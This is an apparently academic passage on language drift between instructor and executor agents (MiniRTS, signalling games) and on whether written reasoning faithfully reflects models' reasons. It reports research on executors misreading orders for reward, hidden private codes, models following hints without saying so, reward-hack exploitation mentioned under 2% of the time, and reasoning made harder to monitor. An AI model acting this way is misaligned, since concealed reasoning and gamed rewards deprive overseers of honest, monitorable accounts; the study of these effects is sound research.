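In the signalling game, suppose there is another task with the opposite rule, in which triangles call for blue and squares for red. Each task has its own instructor, and both send messages to the same executor. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the two instructors send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Those messages are right for the original task and wrong for the reversed one. The average reward is

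J = ½[p₁q + (1 − p₁)(1 − q)] + ½[p₂(1 − q) + (1 − p₂)q]

and the slopes are

∂J/∂p₁ = q − ½

∂J/∂p₂ = ½ − q

∂J/∂q = p₁ − p₂

If the two instructors start out identical, p₁ − p₂ is zero and the executor initially has no reason to change, because reversing the meaning of the words would gain as much reward with one instructor as it would lose with the other. As long as *q* is above one half, p₁ rises and p₂ falls, so p₁ − p₂ becomes positive and *q* rises too. Starting from p₁ = p₂ = 0.2 and q = 0.7, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 1, and "push red" keeps its ordinary meaning.

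This result depends on the instructors starting out identical. If p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.6, the instructors send the wrong word more often than the right one overall, so the executor gains by reversing the words. The same equations show *q* falling from 0.7 to below one half before the instructors correct themselves, and all the meanings reverse. Multitask training also can't repair an executor that starts below one half, because a completely reversed language still earns the full reward in both tasks.

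A further assumption is that a single number describes each player. The executor in the game is equally reliable with both words, so the words keep or lose their meanings together. A neural network could misread "swordman" while still reading "archer" correctly. Jacob and colleagues leave more complex agents and larger sets of messages to future work.

The executor in the game also depends entirely on the message, whereas most real executors can see the scene. An executor that saw the shape and had only one task could learn to press red for triangles and ignore the instructor. But the shape alone doesn't determine the correct button when there are two opposite tasks. Multitask training therefore encourages an executor to use its instructions as well as to keep their meanings, unless it can work out which task it is in.

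### The MiniRTS experiments

To test the remedy in a more complex setting, Jacob and colleagues created versions of MiniRTS with different rules for how much damage each kind of soldier does to the others. Spearmen do the most damage to cavalry under the original rules, cavalry do under variant B, and swordmen do under variant C. Enemy cavalry therefore call for a different order in each version, much like the triangle in the two signalling tasks.

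They trained the behaviour-cloned agent further in two ways. Joint training used one instructor and one executor under the original rules. Multitask training used the original rules and variants B and C, with a separate instructor for each and one shared executor. To check whether the meanings of words had drifted, they paired the trained executors with the original cloned instructor, which still used words as the human players had. The table gives win rates against rule-based opponents under the original rules, each based on 2,000 games.

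| Executor's training | With the instructor it trained with | With the human-imitating instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning only | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Joint | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Multitask | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Joint, three times as many games | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Multitask, three times as many games | 90.6% | 67.2% |

Both kinds of executor won far less often with the human-imitating instructor, with win rates falling from 65.7% to 48.4% for one and from 76.5% to 60.7% for the other. Some of this loss could be due to drift, because a human-style order may no longer produce the action it describes. But the human-imitating instructor is also a weaker strategist, because it wasn't trained on wins and losses. Even an executor with perfect English would lose games if it carried out bad orders. Both falls therefore combine the effects of drift and worse orders.

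Comparing the two executors with the same instructor avoids part of this problem. The multitask executor won 60.7% of its games and the jointly trained one 48.4%, which Jacob and colleagues interpret as a sign of less drift. However, the multitask executor had played 15,000 games under each of three sets of rules, while the jointly trained one had played 15,000 in total. When the jointly trained executor was given three times as many games, it won 59.2% with the human-imitating instructor, only 1.5 points less than the multitask executor. Each figure comes from 2,000 games, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. An executor can also win more often because it has become better at moving its soldiers, without becoming better at understanding orders.

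Pairing the reward-trained instructor with the cloned executor, a combination missing from the results, would help because the cloned executor has had no chance to learn a private code. If the instructor has found better strategies and still expresses them in words with their ordinary meanings, this pair should win clearly more than 30.3% of its games. If it does no better, the instructor may depend on meanings that only its training partner has learned, or on that partner's greater skill.

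More convincing evidence comes from variant D, which none of these executors had encountered. Jacob and colleagues trained an instructor separately on variant D, then paired it with the multitask executor. The pair won 88.3% of its games. The same executor won 41% with an instructor from a different variant and 33.2% with one that chose messages at random. The executor and rules were the same in all three cases, so the instructions must have made the difference.

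The instructor and executor in the winning pair had not trained together, so they couldn't have agreed on a code during training. Both began from the same cloned agent, whose words came from human players. The pair most likely won 88.3% of its games because the executor still responded to many important orders roughly as people would. With the jointly trained executor, the same instructor won 74.8%, or 85.9% after the longer training. On variants D, E and F, the multitask executor did 2.4 to 4.2 points better than the jointly trained executor that had played the same total number of games. Multitask training thus seems to have reduced drift, but probably by less than the comparison between 60.7% and 48.4% suggests.

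### Comparing orders with actions word by word

A win rate combines all the messages in a game, so it can't show which words have changed meaning. Jacob and colleagues therefore made a table comparing the unit named in each order with the unit the executor trained. They drew messages uniformly at random, gave them to the executor and recorded its actions. They then kept only the cases in which the message contained "create", "build", "train" or "make" and the name of a unit, and the executor trained a unit. Each cell gives the proportion of orders for one unit that led the executor to train a particular unit, either the same one or a different one.

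If every word kept its meaning, all the cases would lie on the diagonal, where the unit ordered and the unit built are the same. Summed over all rows, the entries off the diagonal came to 2.98 for the jointly trained executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. If there are six rows, one for peasants and one for each of the five kinds of soldier, the jointly trained executor built the wrong unit in about 50% of cases and the multitask one in about 33%, averaged over the rows. Multitask training helped on this measure, but someone reading the instructions would still often have been wrong about what the executor would build.

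Some words changed more than others. Jacob and colleagues observe that spearmen are slightly stronger than swordmen overall, so an executor that builds a spearman when told to build a swordman tends to win more often. They suggest that this makes the meaning of "swordman" especially likely to shift. As in the signalling game, but on a smaller scale, the executor learns to get better results by misinterpreting an order.

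The total doesn't show whether a word has changed its meaning or lost it. The next table compares two invented executors that can train three kinds of soldier.

| Order | Executor that swaps two words | Executor that ignores the order |
|---|---|---|
| "build a spearman" | Always a swordman | Each kind a third of the time |
| "build a swordman" | Always a spearman | Each kind a third of the time |
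| "build an archer" | Always an archer | Each kind a third of the time |
| Total off the diagonal | 2 | 2 |

A reader who knew about the swap could predict the first executor's behaviour perfectly, but no reinterpretation of the words would help predict the other's. We can distinguish the two cases by comparing the rows, which are all the same when orders have no influence. If a word has changed its meaning, its row instead has a high value in a different column.

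How Jacob and colleagues selected cases also affects the totals. An order drawn at random may be impossible to carry out because the agent has no barracks or not enough money. If the executor then trains some other unit, the case counts as a departure from the word's ordinary meaning, even though the executor could not have obeyed. Orders that lead to no training are left out of the table, so an executor that usually ignores "build a spearman" but builds spearmen whenever it does respond would have a perfect row.

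A better table would use the saved positions of a swap test. The researcher would choose positions in which every unit was available and affordable, insert each order in each position, and record the next unit trained, adding a column for "none". The researcher would also run the test on the cloned executor, because without that baseline it isn't clear how much of the 1.98 came from drift during reinforcement learning and how much from mistakes the executor was already making.

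### Fluent sentences with private meanings

Jacob and colleagues kept the MiniRTS instructor's fixed list of 500 human sentences so that changes in grammar would not affect the experiment. This restriction also means that someone reading only the messages could not have detected the drift, because people had written every sentence.

An earlier experiment shows that such a restriction doesn't protect even true messages. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. They distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the sentences stop being fluent, as when one speaker produced "it is camping camping". In semantic drift, the words no longer fit the picture, as when "tree" came to refer to the ground. In pragmatic drift, the listener takes more from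 a message than a person would.

One experiment tested whether pragmatic drift could happen on its own. The speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and accurate. The experiment then compared how often the trained listener and human listeners picked the right picture.

| Parts that learned from the shared reward | Trained listener | Human listeners |
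|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| The choice of caption and the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| The choice of caption and both agents' vision | 96% | 88% |

As more of the system learned from the shared reward, the trained listener did better and people did worse. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so people could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the message might have come to mean that Mike had a yellow hat, or even that the picture had darker pixels. An instructor that picks from 500 sentences could develop the same kind of code. For example, "Attack." sent early could mean one thing to the executor, and "Attack now" could mean another.

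The most direct test of ordinary meaning is to give the messages to people and see what they do. In MiniRTS, a person could act as the executor, first with the reward-trained instructor and then with the cloned one. People would still differ from the trained executor in skill, but they would rely only on the ordinary meanings of the words. If they performed worse with the reward-trained instructor, even though it wins more often with its own executor, that would be strong evidence of a private code.

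Researchers had proposed several remedies before multitask training. Lazaridou and colleagues penalised the speaker for moving away from the probabilities of the language model it started as. This made the captions more fluent and raised human listeners' success from 62% to 69%, but the original captioning model, with no reward training, had reached 78%. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied two translation systems that communicate through an intermediate language, which drifted greatly when reward training considered only the final translation. It proposed tying the intermediate sentences to pictures, so that they have to stay accurate as well as fluent. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method in which a copy of the agent trains to succeed at the task, the original agent imitates examples from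 the copy, and the cycle repeats. This reduced drift in a signalling game and a translation game and improved results on the task. In 2025, Toquebiau and colleagues trained agents to produce and interpret human-defined descriptions of what they observe, and reported that the agents worked better with new partners.

### What freezing the executor achieves

Another remedy is to avoid joint training by freezing the executor, as Ahuja and colleagues did. The executor then responds to each sentence in each situation as it did before training.

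In the signalling game, this means holding *q* constant. With *q* at 0.7, the instructor's slope is always 0.4, so *p* rises from 0.2 to 1 and the words keep their meaning. The expected reward stops rising at 0.7 because the executor still misreads 30% of the messages. Freezing therefore prevents the reversal that joint training would have caused, but results in a lower reward.

The same formula shows the limit of the method. If the frozen executor misreads a word more than half the time, the instructor's slope is negative, so the instructor learns to use that word incorrectly. For example, the robot executor described earlier picked up some other object whenever the planner wrote "grasp the screw". If moving that object earned a reward, an instructor could learn to write "grasp the screw" to get it moved, adopting the executor's mistake even though the executor hadn't changed.

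Lazaridou and colleagues trained speakers with a fixed listener, which had learned in advance from captions chosen to tell the pictures apart. One speaker, which learned to choose among candidate captions, succeeded 93% of the time with the listener but 86% with people. Another, which learned to write captions and earn the reward at the same time, reached 80% with the listener and 68% with people. A third, which chose captions by estimating which picture a listener would infer from them, reached 88% with the listener and 87% with people. So a fixed listener doesn't guarantee that messages will work as well for people, although some ways of training leave little or no gap.

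Even if the executor understands every sentence as a person would, training with reward can lead the instructor to choose sentences for their effects. Ahuja and colleagues trained their instructor on both imitation and reward, testing different weights for the two objectives. The agent did reasonably well on the easy tasks as long as each objective had some weight. The hard tasks, which included distracting objects, required comparable weights, and the agent did poorly on them when either objective had a thousand times the weight of the other.

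The instructions therefore stay ordinary largely because of the imitation objective. Freezing the executor fixes what a sentence does, while imitation discourages the instructor from using a sentence where people wouldn't. Imitation can conflict with the reward objective, and reward can then have more influence on which instructions are chosen. Successful attempts took many more instructions on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, and the instructions were more varied. "Move back" and "Move forward" were more frequent on the hard tasks, possibly because the agent had to look around for the right object, as Ahuja and colleagues suggest.

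That would be an ordinary use of the words, and the extra "Drop it" commands in the hard tasks may be ordinary too, since a person would also say "drop it" if the executor had picked up the wrong object. But the instructor could also have learned that the sentence interrupts a stuck executor, whatever it is holding. Counting how often the agent was holding something when the order came, and how often it then let go, would easily separate the two possibilities. If it was often empty-handed, a person who read "Drop it" would be misled about what was happening, even though the executor still understood the words as it had learned to from people.

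### Prompts and advice for frozen language models

The same arrangement occurs on a larger scale with language models, because developers often can't or don't want to retrain the model that receives the instructions. Early work on optimising prompts for frozen models gave reasons for concern. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) studied continuous prompts, lists of numerical vectors that a training procedure adjusts until a frozen model does a task well. One can read such a prompt by replacing each vector with the word whose own vector is most similar.

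Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts for five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They added a penalty that pulled each prompt towards one of 62 unrelated texts, which were either definitions of other tasks or random sentences. On average, the resulting prompts matched the unrelated text almost word for word and lost about 2% or less of their accuracy, except on one task where both the match and the accuracy were slightly worse. For film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. A prompt that reads like the definition of one task can therefore make the model do another.

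This result doesn't carry over directly to instructions in words. GPT-2 received the vectors, which the words only approximately translated, whereas an executor that receives the sentence itself has no hidden vector to respond to. Training also backpropagated the error on each task through the network, which gives a more precise signal than a reward for the final result. However, Khashabi and colleagues mention that Shin and colleagues had already used an automatic search to find prompts made of actual words, and people could not read those either. Freezing the model therefore doesn't make prompts readable if the search selects them only for performance.

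More recent systems start with an instructor that already writes good English, and their instructions have stayed readable. The instructor in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* trained for 200 rounds on 960 problems, writing subtasks for frozen models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It earned 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer from a valid plan, and 0 for an unusable plan. Training did not penalise it for moving away from its original language, yet the published subtasks are ordinary requests, such as "Implement the algorithm described by the previous agent in Python". With training, the instructor learned to ask for plans and to have other models check the work.

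Drift may not be visible because the receiving models learned from enormous amounts of human text, so a clear request is probably the easiest way to get a good result from them. The short training may also have helped. In an additional stage, the researchers gave the instructor a different random selection of models for each problem, which should discourage wording that works for only one of them. This roughly reverses the multitask training in MiniRTS, since one instructor works with many executors. But the researchers did this to make the system adaptable, and didn't test whether it affected the meaning of the subtasks. Their examples are in fluent English, as were the 500 sentences in MiniRTS.

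A stronger test is to give the instructions to a model that took no part in the training. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write advice for larger frozen ones, rewarding them based on the larger model's output. On a set of tax calculations, an advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised that model's accuracy from 64.8% to 76.8%. The same advisor raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The larger gain with a different model suggests that the advice didn't depend on a quirk of GPT-4.1 mini, although the test set contained only 25 examples.

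Reward training can also make the words more accurate. In another task, the advisor had to help GPT-4o mini write reviews for people whose preferred length the advisor didn't know. For a user called Matei, who wanted 10 words, it recommended 500 to 600 before training and "about 8-10 words" afterwards. The advisor could influence the review only through its advice, so it earned more reward by learning each user's preference and stating it.

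The advice was still partly specific to the model used in training. The reward for review length is 1 when the length is exactly right and falls as the error grows. With GPT-4o mini the reward averaged 0.94, which means missing the target length by about 6%. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet it averaged 0.836, a miss of about 20%, although this was far better than the 0.433 that Claude scored without advice. Asawa and colleagues attribute such gaps to the advice being "especially tailored" to the original model. As with the MiniRTS pairings, the gap could also be due to differences between the models, since Claude might follow length instructions less precisely.

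Tailored advice can be harmless, for example when it spells out a step that one model tends to forget. It becomes misleading when the advisor changes what it states to compensate for the model's habits. If GPT-4o mini tends to write slightly more than it is asked to, advice to write 8 words may be the best way to get 10. A model that followed the advice exactly would write too little, and a person reading the advice would think Matei wanted shorter reviews than he does. The published advice for Matei fits this explanation, but a user who preferred 1,000 words got advice to write exactly 1,000. Comparing each user's recommended length with their preferred length, and with the length of each model's review, would show whether the advisor reports the preference or corrects for the model.

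## Testing whether the instruction gives the instructor's reason

Even if an executor follows every order and understands every word as a person would, the order "build a spearman" explains only why the executor built one. The instructor is also a neural network, so its choice of that order still needs explaining.

An instruction can be easy to understand without giving the instructor's reason for it. In MiniRTS, Hu and colleagues saw their instructor order attacks with units the agent did not have. If the order was to attack with dragons, for example, a reader would naturally assume that the agent had dragons and that this was a good moment to use them. That explanation would be false, and the order doesn't suggest another.

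The order could have come about in several ways. The instructor learned from what people typed, and people who had dragons may often have ordered dragon attacks at that stage of the game. Nothing in its design excludes stock sentences that the agent can't carry out. Its inputs also include the current order and how long that order has been in force, so "attack" might tend to follow "build a dragon" even when the agent never managed to build one.

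A sensible order could also have any of these origins. Nobody would notice, because the reason readers supply would happen to be true of the scene, even if it wasn't the reason the instructor acted on, in Davidson's sense.

### Changing what the reason names

To test whether enemy cavalry were the reason for "build a spearman", a researcher can remove them from the observation and have the instructor write a new instruction. This compares I(m | o) with I(m | o′), where o′ is the same observation without the cavalry. Unlike in a swap test, the agent produces both the instruction and the action, so there are four possible results.

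| Instruction | Action | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The cavalry mattered to both, but may have influenced the action directly |
| Changes | Stays the same | The cavalry mattered to the instruction, and something else determined the action |
| Stays the same | Changes | The executor responded to the cavalry, and the instruction had another cause |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither depended on the cavalry in this position |

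Deleting cavalry from the map in MiniRTS would not remove them from the instructor's running average of enemy units, so the researcher has to change both. If the instructor responds to either cavalry or an enemy stable, it will also write the same order when only one of them is removed. Removing them separately and then together would reveal this.

The table gives an invented example of what a researcher might find. It lists the chance that the instructor writes "build a spearman" in one position and in three altered versions of that position.

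| Version of the position | Chance of "build a spearman" |
|---|---|
| Original, with cavalry, a stable and the previous order "build a barracks" | 0.60 |
| Cavalry removed | 0.55 |
| Cavalry and stable removed | 0.50 |
| Cavalry and stable kept, previous order changed to "mine with all peasants" | 0.10 |

This instructor writes the order mostly because the previous one was for a barracks, though a reader would assume the cavalry was the reason. The order may still be good play, and the executor may still follow it exactly.

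### Erasing objects from driving scenes

Manalu and colleagues ran this kind of test on three driving models, alongside the text edits described earlier. Driving models suit the test well because their text often includes a reason, as in "nudge right due to the stopped truck".

The researchers took the objects from each model's own reasoning, so the three models had different sets of objects even for the same recordings. They extracted the phrase that named the key object and checked that it referred to a single, removable physical object. A detection program located the object in the first frame where it was visible, and other software traced its outline through the later frames of every camera that showed it. People then corrected the outlines.

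To choose a program for erasing the objects, the researchers had five annotators rate the results of three candidates on a five-point scale. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, partly because it also removes shadows, reflections and glare. The red glow of tail lights, for example, could reveal a truck that had been erased. The researchers discarded scenes in which such traces remained, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

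Each model then wrote new reasoning and produced a new path from the altered images. The new text never cited the erased object as present or relevant, but the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre the text described. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs and give no rate, so the mismatches could be common or rare.

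The result for the text is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy to pass, since a program that only captioned images would also stop mentioning a truck that was no longer there. The claim about reasons is supported only if the stated *decision* changes, and changes more than it does when the researchers erase something the text doesn't mention. Erasing a parked car of similar size from the same scene would be a useful control, because any edit to the images might disturb the model somewhat.

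The mismatches also have more than one possible explanation. The models still received the car's recent motion, recorded while the object was there. If the car had already begun to move right because of the truck, that motion might be enough to keep it on the same path. Sorting all the cases into the four results in the first table, and separating cars that were already reacting from those that weren't, would make the experiment much more informative.

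In the truck example, the truck seems to have been a reason for the sentence but not for the path. For a two-part agent, this would mean that the instructor responded intelligibly to the scene but the executor acted independently of the instruction. A researcher could confirm this by giving the executor the old scene with the new instruction, then the new scene with the old instruction.

### Adding a cue and looking for it in the text

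Removing an object tests whether a stated reason mattered. Researchers can also add something that sways the choice and check whether the text mentions it. They have done this mainly with language models that write out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position when answering new questions. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the written explanations never mentioned the ordering but gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

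In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They inserted six kinds of hint into questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from a stolen answer key. Models switched to the answer suggested by a text hint in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledged relying on the hint.

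The overall rate was 69.7%, but it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained almost none of this variation. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time and the supposed earlier conversation only 35.5%.

These rates also depend heavily on how they are counted. Young's second method accepted any reasoning that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The rate for the professor hint was 97.3% with this method, compared with 53.9% with the judge. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many of those cases the judge did not count it as presenting the professor's view as grounds for the answer. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 figure.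 Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible changes to the model.

Some of the switches may have happened by chance rather than because of the hints, and in those cases reasoning that didn't cite the hint left out no cause. Young ran each question once per condition, and an answer can change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to many tests of explanations on these grounds. Young's settings kept randomness low, but repeating the questions without hints would show how often answers switched anyway.

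Tests on other models show a similar spread. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), wrong hints in medical questions changed the answers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in 72% to 82% of cases. Claude mentioned wrong hints about half the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

Whether a model's reasoning mentions a cue that shaped its answer also depends on where the cue appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with a preference that appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. In all 15, the preference more often shaped the answer without appearing in the reasoning when it came from the tool. In 28 of 30 comparisons, preferences that a model had to infer also went unmentioned more often than explicit ones. An agent's instructor gets most of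 its information from observations and tools rather than from a user, so the tool condition is probably the more relevant one.

### Orders that state no reason

An instructor that writes only "build a spearman" can't acknowledge a cue, so its acknowledgement rate would be zero whatever its reasons were. The first half of the method still works, though. A researcher can add minerals to the agent's stock, change how long the current order has been in force, or insert a harmless enemy unit, and measure how the probabilities of the 500 sentences shift. This gives a list of the things that influence the instructor.

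Researchers can then compare the list with what readers assume, since readers have to supply their own explanation for a bare order. People could look at saved positions along with the orders and name the feature that each order responded to. The researcher would change that feature and let the instructor write again. The share of positions in which the order changed would measure how often readers had named a feature that mattered. If it were only 20%, readers would mostly be inventing reasons, however sensible. The same procedure would help with the "Drop it" commands discussed earlier, because a reader will assume that the agent is holding the wrong object.

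Young's comparison of reasoning with final answers is relevant when the instructor is a language model that reasons before it writes an order. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young describes this as suppression, but much of the gap may arise simply because the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, an order resembles the final answer, so a user who sees only the orders misses most of what the reasoning would have revealed.

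Instructors trained on reward call for extra caution. Young also cites Chen, Benton and colleagues, who found that models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. An instructor rewarded for winning could similarly come to rely on a quirk of its opponents or its executor without mentioning it in its orders.

### The dispute over written reasoning

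Barez and colleagues deny that written reasoning amounts to an explanation of a model's answer. For reasoning to explain an answer, they require that its steps be sound, that the answer depend causally on those steps, and that the steps disclose all the relevant causes. Reasoning that affects the answer can still fail the third condition if something unwritten also affects the answer.

Some of the evidence comes from arithmetic. Some models write down a wrong intermediate result, such as 16 for the length of a triangle's side, and later use the correct value of 13 without any correction in the text. Researchers also traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a remembered table of approximate sums with a separate calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying digits from column to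 column. The model gave this account after answering, so the case is more relevant to agents' explanations of past actions than to text written before an action.

Barez and colleagues suspect that the problem comes partly from the design of the networks, which can follow several routes to an answer in parallel, while a sentence can describe only one at a time. They also worry that researchers often overlook this. Of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning, 244 presented it as a way of interpreting the model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

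Their opponents mostly accept these findings but reject the standard. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, rather than whether it includes everything that affected the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, prefers to see the text as a scratchpad for work that a model can't easily do in one go. On this view, a model can leave out a simple hint because it can use the hint without writing anything down, but leaving out a long calculation would be much harder.

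The newest replication, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), tested this idea on eleven models. It extended an experiment in which the model had to evaluate an arithmetic expression before it could follow the hint, adding other kinds of hint and varying their difficulty. Models followed the hint without mentioning it at a rate of at most 0.30 for every combination of model and kind of hint. Surprisingly, the rate was also low where the models could have worked out the hint silently. The paper conjectures that later stages of training entrench a habit of writing things down. If so, the habit could weaken when training changes, whereas a model that needs the text to work out the hint has to keep writing something.

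*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how the two sides' findings fit together. A model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which fact to mention next. A hint can bias each choice slightly, so that every step looks reasonable but the model still reaches the answer the hint favoured. The written steps would then help produce the answer, and changing them would change it, but they would not mention the hint's influence. Similarly, an instruction in a hierarchical agent may completely control the executor without revealing any of the instructor's reasons for writing it.

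Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend explanations on different grounds. They think tests with hints are becoming less useful because newer models fall for hints less often, although hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model, in Young's study. Their own test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do in a similar case. A model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first one's verdict on a patient who differs in one or two respects, with and without the explanation. The score is

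gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, each model's average gain was between 11% and 37%.

This is better evidence than successful forecasts in unchanged conditions, because it concerns what happens when the case changes, as Woodward's account of explanation requires. But much of the gain did not depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain was still 28% to 33%. A model's own explanation added only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points to that. This difference was consistent across five families of models, so the explanations do seem to contain a little information specific to the model that wrote them.

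For each model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though the principle it had cited implied that sex was irrelevant. Researchers could test instructors in the same way, by changing something that the stated reason implies should make no difference.

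Written reasoning may also become less useful for this purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This finding is based largely on tests in which the researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring.

Barez and colleagues are right that a readable instruction doesn't fully account for its own causes, though designers who call their agents interpretable often give the impression that it does. The argument that the text is informative is strongest when the instructor has to work something out in words, as when an orchestrator divides a large programming task into parts that depend on one another. It is weaker for "build a spearman", which the MiniRTS instructor selects in one pass through its network, so whatever led to the choice never had to be put into words.

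### Adding "because"

One remedy is to make the instructor state its reasons, as in "build a spearman because the enemy has cavalry". This gives researchers a claim to test, which the order alone does not, because they can remove the cavalry and see whether the order changes. Stated reasons would also expose some mistakes without any experiment. If an instructor ordered an attack "because we have two dragons", a simple program could check this reason against the game state and flag the order as impossible if the dragons did not exist.

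But the clause is another output of the same network. An instructor that learned to write reasons by imitating people could give acceptable reasons that didn't affect its choice, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's film review.

The position of the clause affects what it could explain. Language models write one word after another, so a reason that follows the order can't have helped to produce it, although the cavalry might have influenced both. The Alpamayo sentences have this form, with the manoeuvre first and the cause after it. If the instructor writes the reason *r* first, its choice of order becomes

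I(m | o) = Σᵣ R(r | o) · I(m | r, o)

where R is the chance of each reason given the observation. This has the same structure as the original formula for an instructor and an executor. The reason can now influence the order, but the observation can still bypass it, so the whole problem recurs inside the instructor. The same tests apply as well. A researcher could replace "the enemy has cavalry" with "the enemy has dragons", keep the scene fixed, and see whether the instructor orders an archer.

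Asking for reasons can also change the behaviour those reasons are meant to explain. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which language models predicted less accurately when they had to explain themselves. An instructor might also issue different orders when it has to justify them, so a designer should compare its orders with and without the clause. The designer should also remove the clause before passing the order on. Otherwise the executor might respond to the word "cavalry" in the reason rather than to "spearman" in the order, and a swap test on the order alone would miss this.

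A stated reason that doesn't match the game state is therefore easier to deal with than one that does. When the clause mentions cavalry and the enemy has cavalry, checking it against the game state doesn't show whether the cavalry was the instructor's reason. Testing that requires removing the cavalry and seeing what the instructor writes.

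## Scoring and training for agreement between words and actions

Swap tests are slow because someone has to find a suitable replacement for each instruction and run the agent again, so developers often use a consistency score instead. A judge, usually another AI model, compares the agent's words with the actions that followed and rates how well they match.

Developers can also use the judge to improve the agent. They can have the agent propose several actions and carry out one the judge accepts, or they can train the agent with a reward for agreement. Selecting among actions can only produce agreement by changing the action, because the words are already fixed, while training can also change the words.

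### Selecting an action that fits the plan

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, use selection to improve a robot model that writes a plan before it moves. The plan lists the steps of the task, the steps already done and the next one, such as "pick up the soup". The model was better at planning than at acting. In one test on familiar tasks every plan was correct, and most failures came from the movements, as when the robot grasped the cream cheese instead of the soup. The method adds three stages after each new plan:

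1. The model samples ten sequences of movements, each of which ends when the model is ready to write again.
2. Each sequence runs in its own copy of a simulator.
3. GPT-4o compares images from the start of the task and the end of the sequence with the next step of the plan, and answers yes or no. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 50 attempts at each task. They compared it with three systems built on the same base model. Two wrote no plan, and one of these used a critic trained on recorded demonstrations to choose among ten short movements. The third wrote plans and acted without any check. The table gives success rates after training on the largest of three datasets.

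| Tasks | No plan | No plan, with critic | Plan, no check | Plan and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

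Selection can make the plan a real cause of the action, even if the network that produces the movements ignores it. Suppose a robot picks up the soup in 30% of its sequences and the cream cheese in the other 70%, whatever its plan. The chance that at least one of ten sequences picks up the soup is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

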